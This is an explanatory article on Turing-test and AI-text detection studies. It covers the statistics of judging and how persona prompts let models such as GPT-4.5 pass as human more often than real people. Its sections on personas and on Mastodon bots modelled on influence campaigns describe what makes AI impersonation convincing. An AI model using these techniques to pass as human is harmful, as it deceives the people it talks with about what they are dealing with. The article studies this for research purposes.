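# Can people tell AI text from human text? How the answer depends on who is imitated and who judges

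## How detection studies work and what their numbers mean

Much of the text generated by large language models, a type of AI system, now reads as if a person had written it. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people can tell the difference. In a typical experiment, a participant called the judge reads a text or chats with an unseen partner, then decides whether the words came from a human or an AI system. These experiments descend from a game that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Their results are relevant to laws that require AI systems to identify themselves and to tests of how well a model could deceive people.

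Results vary widely between studies. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a person and a machine side by side. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions described a particular kind of young person to play, and 36% of the time when they did not. Studies of written text also disagree. The 19 readers recruited by Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) for *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* averaged 87.6% correct, while the 214 participants tested by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) in *TURING* averaged about 59% on a set of texts where guessing would score 50%. The results differ partly because the models, texts and people differ, and partly because the percentages measure different things.

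### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a less vague one. He began with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when the players were a man and a woman.

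So the imitator had a specific kind of person to imitate from the start. Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant the machine to imitate a woman too. Later in the paper he gives the part opposite the machine to a man, and the philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of the paper, thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a machine that could pass as a woman. But Copeland insists that the man-and-woman version is part of the test because it sets the machine's target, which is the rate at which a human imitator fools the interrogator.

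In the 1952 BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", according to Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum. This left it free to pose as a foreigner with a limited grasp of local culture and vocabulary. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman did much the same in 2014, when it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 33% of the judges at a London competition that it was human. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) notes the subsequent complaint that judges excused a foreign child for bad grammar and gaps in knowledge that they would have held against an adult native speaker.

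The 33% attracted attention because Turing predicted in his 1950 paper that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying correctly after five minutes. Some later writers turned this into a pass mark of 30%. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call that benchmark arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it to define success.

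### Three designs

The simplest live design is the two-party test, in which the judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is a person or an AI. The largest example by far is "Human or Not", a public online game run by the Israeli company AI21 Labs. In its first month, more than 1.5 million people made over 10 million guesses. Chats lasted two minutes, and players had 20 seconds to write each message of at most 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five. When two people were paired, each was both judge and subject, and many spent part of the chat trying to prove they were human.

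In their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen assigned participants to separate roles and limited chats to five minutes. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and told one group to convince a stranger that they were human. Everyone else judged a single partner, which was one of those people, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Studies with this design usually score each kind of partner, including people, by its pass rate, the share of chats in which judges call that kind of partner human.

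A three-party test follows Turing's layout. In the 2025 study, the judge questioned a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The machine's win rate is the share of tests in which the judge chose the machine. The judges' accuracy is the remaining share, so a win rate of 73% means an accuracy of 27%. Jones and Bergen expected this test to be harder for machines than the two-party test, because the judge can compare the machine with an actual person instead of a memory of how people chat.

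In the third design, the judge reads finished text and can't ask questions to follow up a suspicion. Researchers can still make the task easier or harder by changing how they present the texts. Wang and colleagues used four layouts: a single text; a pair with one human text; a triplet with one human text and two machine texts; and a pair in which either, both or neither might be human. Random guessing would be right half the time in the first two layouts, a third of the time with triplets and a quarter of the time in the last layout. Their 87.6% is a simple average across all of these tests, most of which used pairs with exactly one human text.

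### What each study fixes

Any result of this kind depends on four choices, which researchers do not always spell out.

One is the model together with its prompt, the instructions it receives before the chat begins. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier public game in which GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt, though the worst prompts were used in only a handful of games. With a prompt borrowed from "Human or Not", GPT-4 passed in 21% of 43 games, whereas the bots in "Human or Not" had passed about 40% of the time. A pass rate in one game is evidently a poor guide to the pass rate in another, even when the games share part of a prompt.

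Researchers also choose what kind of human, or which particular human, the model imitates. They usually set this with a persona prompt, which gives the model an age, interests, knowledge and a writing style. One bot in "Human or Not" was Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who made spelling mistakes, never used capitals, was bad at maths and refused factual questions. Another was Moses, recruiting for a journey to the promised land. The game mixed many such characters and several underlying models, so its headline figures are averages over imitations of varying quality. If researchers leave out the persona, the model tends to write like a chatbot assistant, and the study then measures how well judges can spot an assistant.

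Results also depend on the people whose chat or text a study compares with the model's. So many players of "Human or Not" pretended to be bots that variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in the human messages. Some of the unpaid volunteers in the 2023 game did the same. This lowers the human score and makes the machines look better by comparison. Studies of finished text rarely have that problem, since a journalist or a student writing an essay was not performing for a judge, but the comparison still depends on which writers the researchers picked.

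Finally, studies differ in who the judges are. Wang and colleagues chose native speakers with training in language technology and experience with model-written text to find the upper limit of human detection. "Human or Not" let anyone play without registering, so Jannai and colleagues could say little about who the players were.

### From percentages to sensitivity

A judge who answers "AI" every time catches every bot, so measuring how well judges can tell AI from human text requires two rates. The hit rate H is the share of AI items that judges call AI, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of human items that they call AI. In a two-party test, H is 100% minus the machine's pass rate, and F is 100% minus the pass rate of the comparison humans.

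Psychologists combine the two with signal detection theory, which, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, applies wherever people have to discriminate between two types of stimulus. The theory treats each text or chat partner as leaving the judge with an impression of how machine-like it was. Impressions of machines vary, impressions of humans vary, and the two sets form two bell curves that may overlap a little or a lot. The judge has a threshold somewhere on this scale and answers "AI" to anything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is the judge's leaning towards one answer, and it shows in where the threshold sits. A common measure of it is c:

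d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is zero for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of zero means that the curves coincide and the judge cannot tell AI text from human text. When AI text is the target to detect, a positive c means that the judge leans towards answering "human".

In "Human or Not", players recognised 60% of bots and 73% of humans, so H is 0.60 and F is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. This gives d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.27) = 0.25 + 0.61, or about 0.87. The bias c is about 0.18, a mild tendency to answer "human".

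Three-party tests need a different formula, because the judge no longer uses a threshold. He or she compares two impressions and picks the less machine-like one. The difference between two varying impressions spreads more widely than either of them, by a factor of √2, and this gives

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

For GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, the accuracy was 27%, so d′ = √2 × z(0.27), or about −0.87. This is the "Human or Not" value with the sign reversed.

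The negative d′ means that judges picked up some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people next to it fairly consistently, but attached the labels the wrong way round. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have split roughly evenly and d′ would have been near zero. Instead, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 185 times and the real person 69 times, so someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Better evidence is what judges need when they perceive no difference, but these judges may instead have lacked an accurate idea of how real people chat.

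The same conversion works for other live tests:

| Source | Machine | Judges' answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues | Mixed bots, two-party | Called 40% of bots and 73% of people human | 0.87 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | ELIZA, two-party | Called ELIZA human in 22% of chats, people in 67% | 1.21 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-4, two-party | Called GPT-4 human in 54% of chats, people in 67% | 0.34 |
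| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | ELIZA, three-party | Picked ELIZA in 23% of tests | 1.04 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | GPT-4.5 without persona, three-party | Picked GPT-4.5 in 36% of tests | 0.51 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | GPT-4.5 with persona, three-party | Picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of tests | −0.87 |

ELIZA provides a rough check on the method. The same program was used in both designs, with different judges a year apart, and the two values are fairly close.

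The formulas assume equal variance, meaning that the two bell curves have the same width. That is doubtful for a game like "Human or Not", where Maria and Moses may have left judges with a far wider range of impressions than ordinary players did. If the widths differ, d′ in a two-party test shifts when judges merely become more or less suspicious, and a single pair of rates is not enough to tell whether they differ. Pooling thousands of judges with different thresholds into one pair of rates also tends to shrink d′. Jones and Bergen avoided pooling in 2023 by calculating d′ for each judge, but 88% of their participants had played fewer than four games, and a judge with a perfect record has a rate of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. They used a standard correction, adding half a hit or half a false alarm to each count and one to each total. The values in the table are good for comparing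 sizes and signs, but they are not precise to the second decimal.

Sensitivity also helps compare the two studies of written text. Judging one text at a time is harder than choosing between two, but that explains only a small part of the gap between 59% and 87.6%. An unbiased judge who gets 59% right on single texts has a d′ of about 0.46 and would get about 63% right on pairs. Most of the remaining 25 points or so must come from differences in the texts, the models and the readers.

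### When 50% is not chance

In a two-party test, the chance level for a machine is the rate at which judges call real people human. Many discussions use 50% instead, which is correct only if judges mistake half of all people for machines. Jones and Bergen used 50% in 2024 when they concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because its pass rate of 54% did not differ significantly from that figure. But judges in the same experiment called real people human 67% of the time, significantly more often than they did GPT-4. Measured against that 67%, the "cannot distinguish" in the paper's title is too strong, because judges could distinguish GPT-4 from people a little.

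The authors defend 50% as the right threshold if the question is whether someone online can reliably identify the other party. In 2023 they also suggested that requiring the machine to match the human rate may be unfair, since the machine has to deceive while people only have to be honest. Both arguments concern what should count as passing, and neither shows that a judge who sees no difference would score 50%. The authors also acknowledged that judges who guessed at random would call any partner human 50% of the time, even one that sent no messages. They included ELIZA to check for this, and judges called it human only 22% of the time, so they were evidently paying attention.

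In a three-party test, chance is 50%. The judge knows that exactly one of the two partners is human, so a general tendency to suspect that partners are machines can't shift the score.

Accuracy can also mislead because it depends on the mix of human and AI items, or base rate. In the 2023 game, only 793 of the 4,730 analysed chats had a human partner, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have been right in 83% of them. Too few people were online at once, so some players met one machine after another, and their feedback suggested that they had come to expect a machine. Jones and Bergen excluded 2,104 games for this reason. Turing had seen the need for some safeguard. The jury he imagined in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* judges many times and sometimes faces a real man.

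Players in "Human or Not" guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, 60% with bots and 73% with humans, which implies that about 38% of the guesses concerned bots. If players with the same habits moved to a website where one partner in ten is a bot, their accuracy would rise to about 72% with no gain in skill. In a thousand chats, they would flag 60 of the 100 bots and 243 of the 900 people, so four out of five partners they flagged would be human. Real users might grow less suspicious on such a site and flag fewer people, but they would then miss more of the bots.

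## Live chats in which one model plays different people

A programmer can help a program pass as human by improving it or by choosing a person who is easy to imitate. Early programmers relied heavily on the choice of person because their programs could barely interpret what people typed. A language model can play nearly anyone, so researchers can now keep the model fixed, change the person it plays, and measure how often it still passes as human.

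### Characters that excused weak programs

In 1972, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues described PARRY, a program that played a patient with paranoia. Jones and Bergen note that, like ELIZA, it matched patterns in the incoming text and filled in prepared replies. Such programs repeatedly fail to follow the conversation. This would seem strange from most people, but a paranoid patient might well ignore a question, take offence at it or return to an old grievance, so PARRY's evasions fitted the character. ELIZA played a psychotherapist, who can answer almost anything with another question and never has to supply a fact.

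In 2001, three programmers in Saint Petersburg wrote Eugene Goostman, the program that posed as a Ukrainian boy whose age and imperfect English excused his mistakes. It came second in the 2005 and 2008 Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots, and fooled 29% of the judges at an event in 2012, two years before its better-known result of 33%. Because all these results come from a single character, they can't show how much of the program's success was due to the character and how much to the software.

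### The public test of 2023

Jones and Bergen built 45 AI players for their public website in 2023. Each combined a model (GPT-4 or GPT-3.5), a prompt, and a temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Visitors recruited through social media chatted with one partner for up to five minutes, then judged whether it was a human or an AI.

Much of the prompt was the same for every player. It contained the rules of the game, recent news, a request to keep most messages under 30 characters, and an instruction not to understand languages that the character wouldn't know. The software added a common American first name and a city. It drew the city from the places where the site's visitors lived, giving more weight to those where somebody was likely to be online at that hour. It also delayed each reply to imitate reading, thinking and typing. Jones and Bergen then added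 a persona, which was the part they varied.

They gave the players random codenames. The table shows eight of the GPT-4 players, along with GPT-3.5's results where Jones and Bergen list them under the same codename. November and Quebec had the same prompt and differed only in temperature. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard way to put a margin of error on a percentage from a small sample.

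| Player | GPT-4's pass rate | Games | 95% interval | GPT-3.5 under this codename |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6% | 18 | 1–26% | – |
| Victor | 17% | 35 | 8–33% | 5% of 21 games |
| AI21 (from "Human or Not") | 21% | 43 | 11–35% | – |
| Juliet | 24% | 68 | 15–35% | 14% of 21 games |
| November | 31% | 446 | 27–35% | 20% of 79 games |
| Quebec | 35% | 92 | 26–45% | – |
| Sierra | 39% | 90 | 29–49% | – |
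| Dragon | 50% | 855 | 46–53% | 14% of 28 games |

Human partners passed in 66% of 793 games, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, passed in 22% of 171. With some prompts, one of the most capable models of 2023 did no better than ELIZA.

In the winning prompt, Dragon, the model was told to play a young, slightly sassy person who had heard about the site on TikTok and wasn't really going to try to convince anyone. This person typed quickly, mostly in lower case, with poor spelling and little punctuation, and never used a full sentence when a word or two would do. They were bad at maths, didn't know much about anything and were happy to admit it. The model was also told to use modern slang only very occasionally, avoid dated slang such as "innit", and take a while to warm up to a stranger. Jones and Bergen had made Dragon by lightly editing the Sierra prompt to make it less informal. Similar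 edits to other prompts did not have the same effect, and the researchers admit that they often couldn't tell which part of a prompt made it work.

The range of pass rates, from 6% to 50%, is one of the least certain results of this test. The 6% comes from the India prompt, which passed in one of 18 games, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The prompts did differ in effectiveness, since the top of Victor's interval is well below the bottom of Dragon's, but the true gap between the best and worst prompts may be much smaller than 44 points.

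The way the software chose prompts made this worse. Before each game against an AI, it drew a random number for every prompt from a distribution based on that prompt's wins and losses so far, then used the prompt with the highest number. Successful prompts therefore got most of the games. A prompt with an unlucky start had few chances to recover, so the lowest rates are probably a little too low as well as uncertain.

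Dragon's judges were also less experienced. Of Dragon's 855 games, 709 were the judge's first, compared with 87 of November's 446. Judges who had played more games were more accurate, so this gave Dragon an advantage. In first games alone, Dragon passed 51% of the time and November 43%, a gap that could easily be chance. Subtracting those games gives pass rates against returning judges of roughly 43% for Dragon and 28% for November. Dragon still looks like the better prompt, but its overall lead of 19 points is partly due to inexperienced judges.

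### Changing one thing at a time

Most of the prompts differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show what helped. Jones and Bergen also ran two small experiments comparing players that differed in a single feature.

One concerned spelling and grammar. In all three comparisons, the version with more errors did better:

| Persona | Fewer errors | More errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sardonic, second version | 20% of 90 games (none) | 24% of 90 games (few) |
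| TikTok, first version | 12% of 16 games (some) | 39% of 90 games (many) |
| TikTok, second version | 35% of 57 games (few) | 50% of 854 games (some) |

The first difference is too small to mean anything, and the second depends on a version that played only 16 games. That both differences go in the same direction is only suggestive. Dragon, the most successful prompt, specified "some" errors, while Sierra specified "many", so adding more errors evidently doesn't always make a prompt more successful.

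The other experiment varied the temperature and found no consistent pattern. Temperature made little difference for the sardonic personas, but with the second TikTok persona, GPT-4 passed in 50% of games at a temperature of 1 and 30% of 80 games at 0.7. This gap is about as large as the one between Dragon and November, even though the persona was the same. Perhaps that persona needs a lot of randomness to sound natural. But the researchers released players in batches and kept improving the delays and locations, so the two versions may also have met different visitors under slightly different conditions. That could also explain some of the apparent effects of persona in the larger table.

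GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 with all four prompts they shared, by 10 to 12 points for Victor, Juliet and November and by 36 for Dragon. This suggests that a good persona is of little use to a model that can't act it out.

The same persona can succeed at different rates in different tests. For a controlled two-party test in 2024, Jones and Bergen adapted Dragon, told the models that they were workers on Prolific, and gave the prompt to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 passed 54% of the time and GPT-3.5 50%, with no significant difference between them. A year earlier, GPT-3.5 had passed 14% of the time with nearly the same persona, and even with a generous margin of error that rate would be at most about 32%. The 2024 test used a later version of GPT-3.5, and its judges were now paid workers who played one game each, so either change could explain the increase.

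### The 19-year-old

The three-party test provides much better evidence because it compares the same models with and without a persona and assigns them to judges at random. Jones and Bergen released the first results as a preprint in 2025. The full version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in PNAS in May 2026 and added a longer experiment.

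They first tried five prompts with seven models and kept the combinations that worked best. The most successful persona was an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. Because the main experiments used new participants, this selection doesn't inflate the persona's score in them. But the results compare a good persona with none, so they are weak evidence of how well an average one would do.

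The prompt for the version without a persona gave no guidance on what sort of human to be, but it did instruct the model to convince an interrogator in a Turing test that it was human. It also included the instructions that people received, a description of the interface, recent news, and facts that participants would all know, such as the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses.

The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human another judge had to identify. As judges, they talked to one machine from each of four groups: GPT-4.5 with the persona, Meta's Llama 3.1 with the persona, one of those two models without the persona, and a baseline that was either ELIZA or GPT-4o without a persona. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages and a little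 over four minutes.

| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 games |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% of 65 games | 42% of 76 games |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% of 108 games | 65% of 139 games |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% of 53 games | 47% of 70 games |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% of 54 games | 25% of 71 games |
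| ELIZA | 18% of 60 games | 27% of 73 games |

The persona added about 41 points for GPT-4.5 with students and 33 with Prolific workers, but only 18 or 19 for Llama with each group. Without the persona, the two models were within five points of each other in both groups, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either. GPT-4.5 was well ahead of Llama only with the persona, when it led by 24 points among students and 11 among workers.

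Which models passed also depends on the definition of a pass. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. By this definition, GPT-4.5 (42%) and Llama (47%) passed with Prolific workers even without the persona, but clearly failed with students. A small sample makes this standard easier to meet. Llama won 47% of 70 games, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 59%. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is far stronger, because its win rate is significantly above 50% in both groups.

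Students were better than Prolific workers at telling every machine in the table from a human. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use what they had in common with the human, by asking about the latest slang or places to eat lunch on campus. Students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

Results for GPT-4o give a rough check on the size of the persona effect. In a student replication of the two-party test, Jones and Bergen gave it the prompt adapted from Dragon, and judges called it human in 77% of chats, compared with 71% for people (a d′ of about −0.2). Without a persona, in the three-party test with students, judges called it human 17% of the time, a d′ of about 1.4. The gap of roughly 1.6 is very close to the difference the persona made for GPT-4.5 among students. The close match may be luck, because the two GPT-4o results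 come from separate experiments, but the size of the effect is not limited to one model or one persona.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Because a five-minute chat leaves little time to tell a model from a person, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment for the PNAS paper in which every game lasted a full 15 minutes. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who completed 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

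Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59%). This was only just significantly above chance after correcting for multiple tests. They picked Llama in 56% of 151 games and ELIZA in 17% of 95.

GPT-5's 59% win rate is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved with Prolific workers in five-minute chats. Both the model and the length of the chat changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the extra time. Llama allows a better comparison because it was tested in both experiments with the same persona. Its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could be chance. In the five-minute games, judges showed some sign of doing better against Llama in longer conversations, so a modest effect of time remains plausible. Even with three times as long to chat, judges could not reliably identify GPT-5 or Llama.

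The long experiment showed that a model can keep up a persona for 15 minutes. It had no version without the persona, so it didn't measure how much the persona contributed.

### Group conversations

The tests so far involve private chats, but *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) used a social network, a private copy of Mastodon. It is the experiment that compares personas and models most directly. The researchers wrote ten personas, most of them based on accounts from real political influence campaigns, and ran each on GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2, making 30 bots. For four days at a time, bots and students discussed news about world politics in replies of under 280 characters. The students then looked through a sample of the accounts and ticked those they believed were bots.

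The paper scores each model and each character by F1, a measure that combines two others. Precision is the share of ticked accounts that really were bots, and recall is the share of bots that participants ticked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For GPT-4, precision was 68% and recall was 23%, which gives an F1 of 34%. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two figures, so it is high only when both are high. Here, a low F1 means the model was hard to detect.

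F1 ranged from 31% to 36% across the three models and from 13% to 59% across the ten characters. The best disguised were a 35-year-old freelance journalist who joked about influencers and punctuation, and a young woman with strong and sometimes aggressive opinions on environmental politics. The worst disguised was a cheerful account meant to enthuse young voters. Radivojevic and colleagues conclude that the persona mattered much more than the model. They also speculate that characters who spread misinformation well are also good at hiding that they are AI. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, because they based the cheerful account on pseudonyms that Donald Trump had used, through which, they say, false information about his wealth got into *Forbes*.

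Small, unequal samples complicate the comparison between persona and model. The researchers received only 36 survey forms, from 26 people. Each form covered half the accounts, so a character's score rests on about 54 verdicts on bots, while a model's rests on 180. Chance will also spread the ten character scores further apart than the three model scores, because there are more of them and each is less reliable. By a rough calculation, if neither persona nor model made any difference, chance would produce a gap of around 20 points between the highest and lowest characters and around 6 between the highest and lowest models. The observed 5-point gap between models is about what chance would produce, while the 46-point gap between characters is well beyond it. The calculation treats verdicts as independent, which they weren't, since the same few students judged many accounts.

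The students also had to play characters, using the same descriptions as the bots, and a character's F1 covers both the bots and the people who played it. If few people played a character, participants had few chances to mistake a human for a bot, which raises the character's precision and therefore its F1. This may account for some of the 46 points.

Participants could tell bots from people to some extent, even though the paper's most prominent figure, 42% of accounts classified correctly, is lower than tossing a coin would give. The figures for the separate models imply that about 71% of the accounts participants assessed were bots, and that they ticked 23% of the bots and 9% of the people as bots. Out of every 100 accounts, they correctly ticked 16 of the 71 bots and left 26 of the 29 people unticked, so they got 42 right. Someone who ticked every account would have scored 71%, and someone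 who ticked none would have scored 29%.

The participants' d′ was about 0.6, lower than in "Human or Not" but clearly above zero. Their accuracy was low because they ticked few boxes. The form counted every empty box as a verdict of "human", which was often wrong because there were so many bots.

Base rates also make a more recent group experiment hard to interpret. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), people and models chatted in rooms of four for three minutes, and then everyone, including the models, was asked to name the humans. The 17 people who took part were 72% accurate. The paper describes this as the share of answers that named every human in the room and nobody else, for which random guessing would be right one time in eight. But it also breaks the figure down by model and reports a precision of 50% and a recall of 66%, which suggests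 that it counts verdicts on individuals. In that case, a judge who called everyone AI would also have scored 72%. Half of those whom the judges called human were models, so wrong picks equalled right ones. Adding the humans they missed makes the total number of errors equal to the number of humans, which is also how many errors a judge would make by calling everyone AI. The judges' d′ on this reading was nevertheless about 1.1, so they distinguished people from models considerably better than chance.

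The March 2026 experiment used small open models from 2025 and earlier. Di Maio and colleagues also matched the prompts to the models, so persona and model changed together. The strongest model tested in this section is GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the win rates above aren't necessarily a limit on what current models can do.

### Why a terse, young, uninformed character helps

PARRY and Eugene Goostman needed characters who would excuse what the programs couldn't do. A language model follows a conversation well enough, but it tends to write long, correct and well-informed answers that few strangers would bother to type, so Dragon and the 19-year-old help mainly by hiding what the model can do.

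Length is the most obvious case. In the chat rooms of Di Maio and colleagues, people wrote an average of 5.3 words per message and the models wrote more than three times as many. A terse character brings the model closer to how people write, but it also gives the judge less evidence. After five minutes of short messages, a judge will have perhaps a few dozen words to go on, most of them small talk. In the three-party test, 61% of games included questions about things like the other person's day or job, which nearly any character can answer in a phrase.

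Playing a character who knows little helps the model pass as human in two ways. If a judge asks for a translation from Amharic or a difficult multiplication, a quick answer would reveal the model, and a character who is bad at maths and speaks only English has a reason not to give one. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, judges who cited a lack of knowledge as their reason for choosing someone as the human were among the most accurate. The character's ignorance also gives the model an excuse when it really can't answer. It may not know today's weather or this morning's news, and "no idea lol" is a natural reply from someone who has already shown that they don't know much. Dragon's ignorance excuses these gaps, as Eugene Goostman's age did.

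A young persona makes the informal style believable. Lower case, missing punctuation and the odd typing error make the model seem less like the polite assistant many judges associate with AI. People in the Turing Hotel chats made about twice as many spelling errors as the models, so errors are some evidence that a writer is human. But the style can also give a model away. In the 2024 test, the most common reasons judges gave for calling GPT-4 an AI included a forced persona and too much informality. This may be why Dragon, which was told to go easy on the slang, did better than Sierra.

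Another explanation is attitude. A witness whose only aim is to prove that they are human can seem to be trying too hard, especially if they bring it up unprompted. Dragon found it funny to have to defend being human, and could tease the judge, ignore a silly request or give an unhelpful answer, whereas companies train chat assistants to be helpful. ELIZA's surprisingly good results in 2023 fit this explanation. Jones and Bergen think it did well partly because it lacked the wordiness and helpfulness that judges associated with language models, and some judges thought it was too bad to be a current AI.

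Finally, the persona suited the setting, because judges would expect a website where strangers play a guessing game to attract young people from TikTok. The same persona would presumably be unconvincing in a solicitor's reply to a client's letter.

This account fits the results, but most of it remains untested. Jones and Bergen tested only spelling errors in isolation, so brevity alone might explain nearly all of the effect. There is also some evidence, from one setting, that a character can pass as human by being warm rather than sassy. León-Domínguez and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, compared three GPT characters and found that judges mistook the most agreeable, Camila, for a human 63.7% of the time. Camila also received the most votes for seeming human, ahead of the neutral Emilia and the disagreeable Valentina.

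### Are these cheap tricks?

An obvious objection is that lower-case letters and slang are fooling the judges. On this view, if a few lines of style instructions can make a failing model win, the test has measured the judges' gullibility and the prompt writer's skill.

Jones and Bergen discuss this objection, which they call "cheap tricks", and concede that the judges' attention to linguistic style gives it some support. They reply that each game in a three-party test compares the machine directly with a person, so the machine has to seem more human than the real person to win. They conclude that superficial tricks alone cannot make a model succeed, although superficial faults can make it fail.

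The conclusion doesn't follow. Direct comparison means that a machine has to seem more human to win, but judges may still be looking for the wrong things. Suppose they decide entirely by looking for slang and typing errors. A machine that produces more of these than the person in the other window will win, and the split screen will only make the difference easier to see. Jones and Bergen's own explanation of GPT-4.5's success supports this. They argue that the test measures how well someone matches the judge's idea of a human, and that a machine can match it better than real people do, which is also why a well-chosen trick would succeed.

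Other results support the reply better than its own argument does. GPT-4.5 and Llama received the same persona and the same advice about style, yet GPT-4.5 won far more often. Something in the model must account for the difference, even if GPT-4.5 is only better at imitating how a teenager types. Llama and GPT-5 also remained convincing for 15 minutes, by which time judges might have seen through a simple trick. But GPT-3.5, already dated in 2024, matched GPT-4 once it adopted Dragon's style, so convincing one judge for five minutes clearly did not require the best model available.

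A more direct test would use software to standardize capitalization, punctuation and spelling in both sides' messages before the judge reads them. If GPT-4.5 still beat the humans, surface style could not explain the result.

Jones and Bergen argue that a model can pass the Turing test even if it needs a persona, because every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and developers could train a model to behave like the 19-year-old without a prompt. The persona experiments do show that the models were better at playing a part than choosing one. Without a persona, the model was still told that it was in a Turing test, but it made poor choices about how to seem human. As Bergen remarks in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take. This was true of the 2025 models in these tests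 and may not last. It is also a small obstacle for anyone who wants to deceive people with a model, since a paragraph describing a teenager is easy to write.

### The people in the other window

GPT-4.5 may have won because it imitated a 19-year-old well, or because the real participants were dull to talk to. The experiments above can't separate these explanations, because none of them tested several personas against each of several kinds of people while keeping the same kind of judges.

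The three-party test comes closest, since it used the same persona with two populations. The students averaged 21 years old, close to the character's age, and the Prolific workers averaged 39. If the persona won mainly by seeming younger and more casual than the person beside it, it should have helped more against the workers. It helped GPT-4.5 slightly less against the workers (33 points) than against the students (41 points), though the difference is well within chance. Participants took turns as judge and witness, so both the judges and the comparison humans differed between the two groups. Workers may have been easier to beat because they chatted less convincingly, because they judged less well, or both.

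In *LLMs Among Us*, the people played the same characters as the bots. This controls for the script, but the human baseline changed with each persona. The design also can't test whether a bot can pass among people who are being themselves, which is what a real user would want to know.

The simplest next step would be to give the persona prompt to some of the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If people given the prompt then beat GPT-4.5 as often as they lost to it, most of its advantage would have come from the prompt. If they still lost, or sounded like adults pretending to be teenagers, more of the advantage would have come from the model itself.

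## Imitating one particular person

The persona that helped GPT-4.5 beat real people was an invented 19-year-old. If a judge asked about the character's job or weekend, the model could make up an answer that nobody could contradict. A model loses this freedom when it imitates someone the judge knows. The judge then has to decide whether the writer is that particular person, so a reply can sound human and still be wrong.

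To imitate a particular person well, a model has to match their style, including how long their messages are, which words and emojis they favour, and whether they use capitals. It needs the facts of their life, such as where they work, and their opinions, including what they would think about something they have never discussed. It also needs the history they share with the judge, which is different for every judge. Ignorance helped when a model played an invented teenager, but a judge will be suspicious if a friend replies "no idea lol" to a question about the holiday they took together last summer.

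Researchers supply this knowledge in two main ways. Fine-tuning trains a model further on the person's writing so that it writes more like them. Retrieval searches an archive of the person's messages before each reply and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, without changing the model.

With either method, somebody has to decide which side of the person to imitate. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated their lead author. An early version that used only his WhatsApp messages, which were with family, was polite and reserved, while another that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious.

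A person's opinions are hard to imitate even with plenty of data. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, who built each imitation of a survey participant from more than 500 of that person's answers. The imitations' answers to other questions correlated only weakly with the real participants' answers (r = 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The imitations did only modestly better than a model given no information about the individual.

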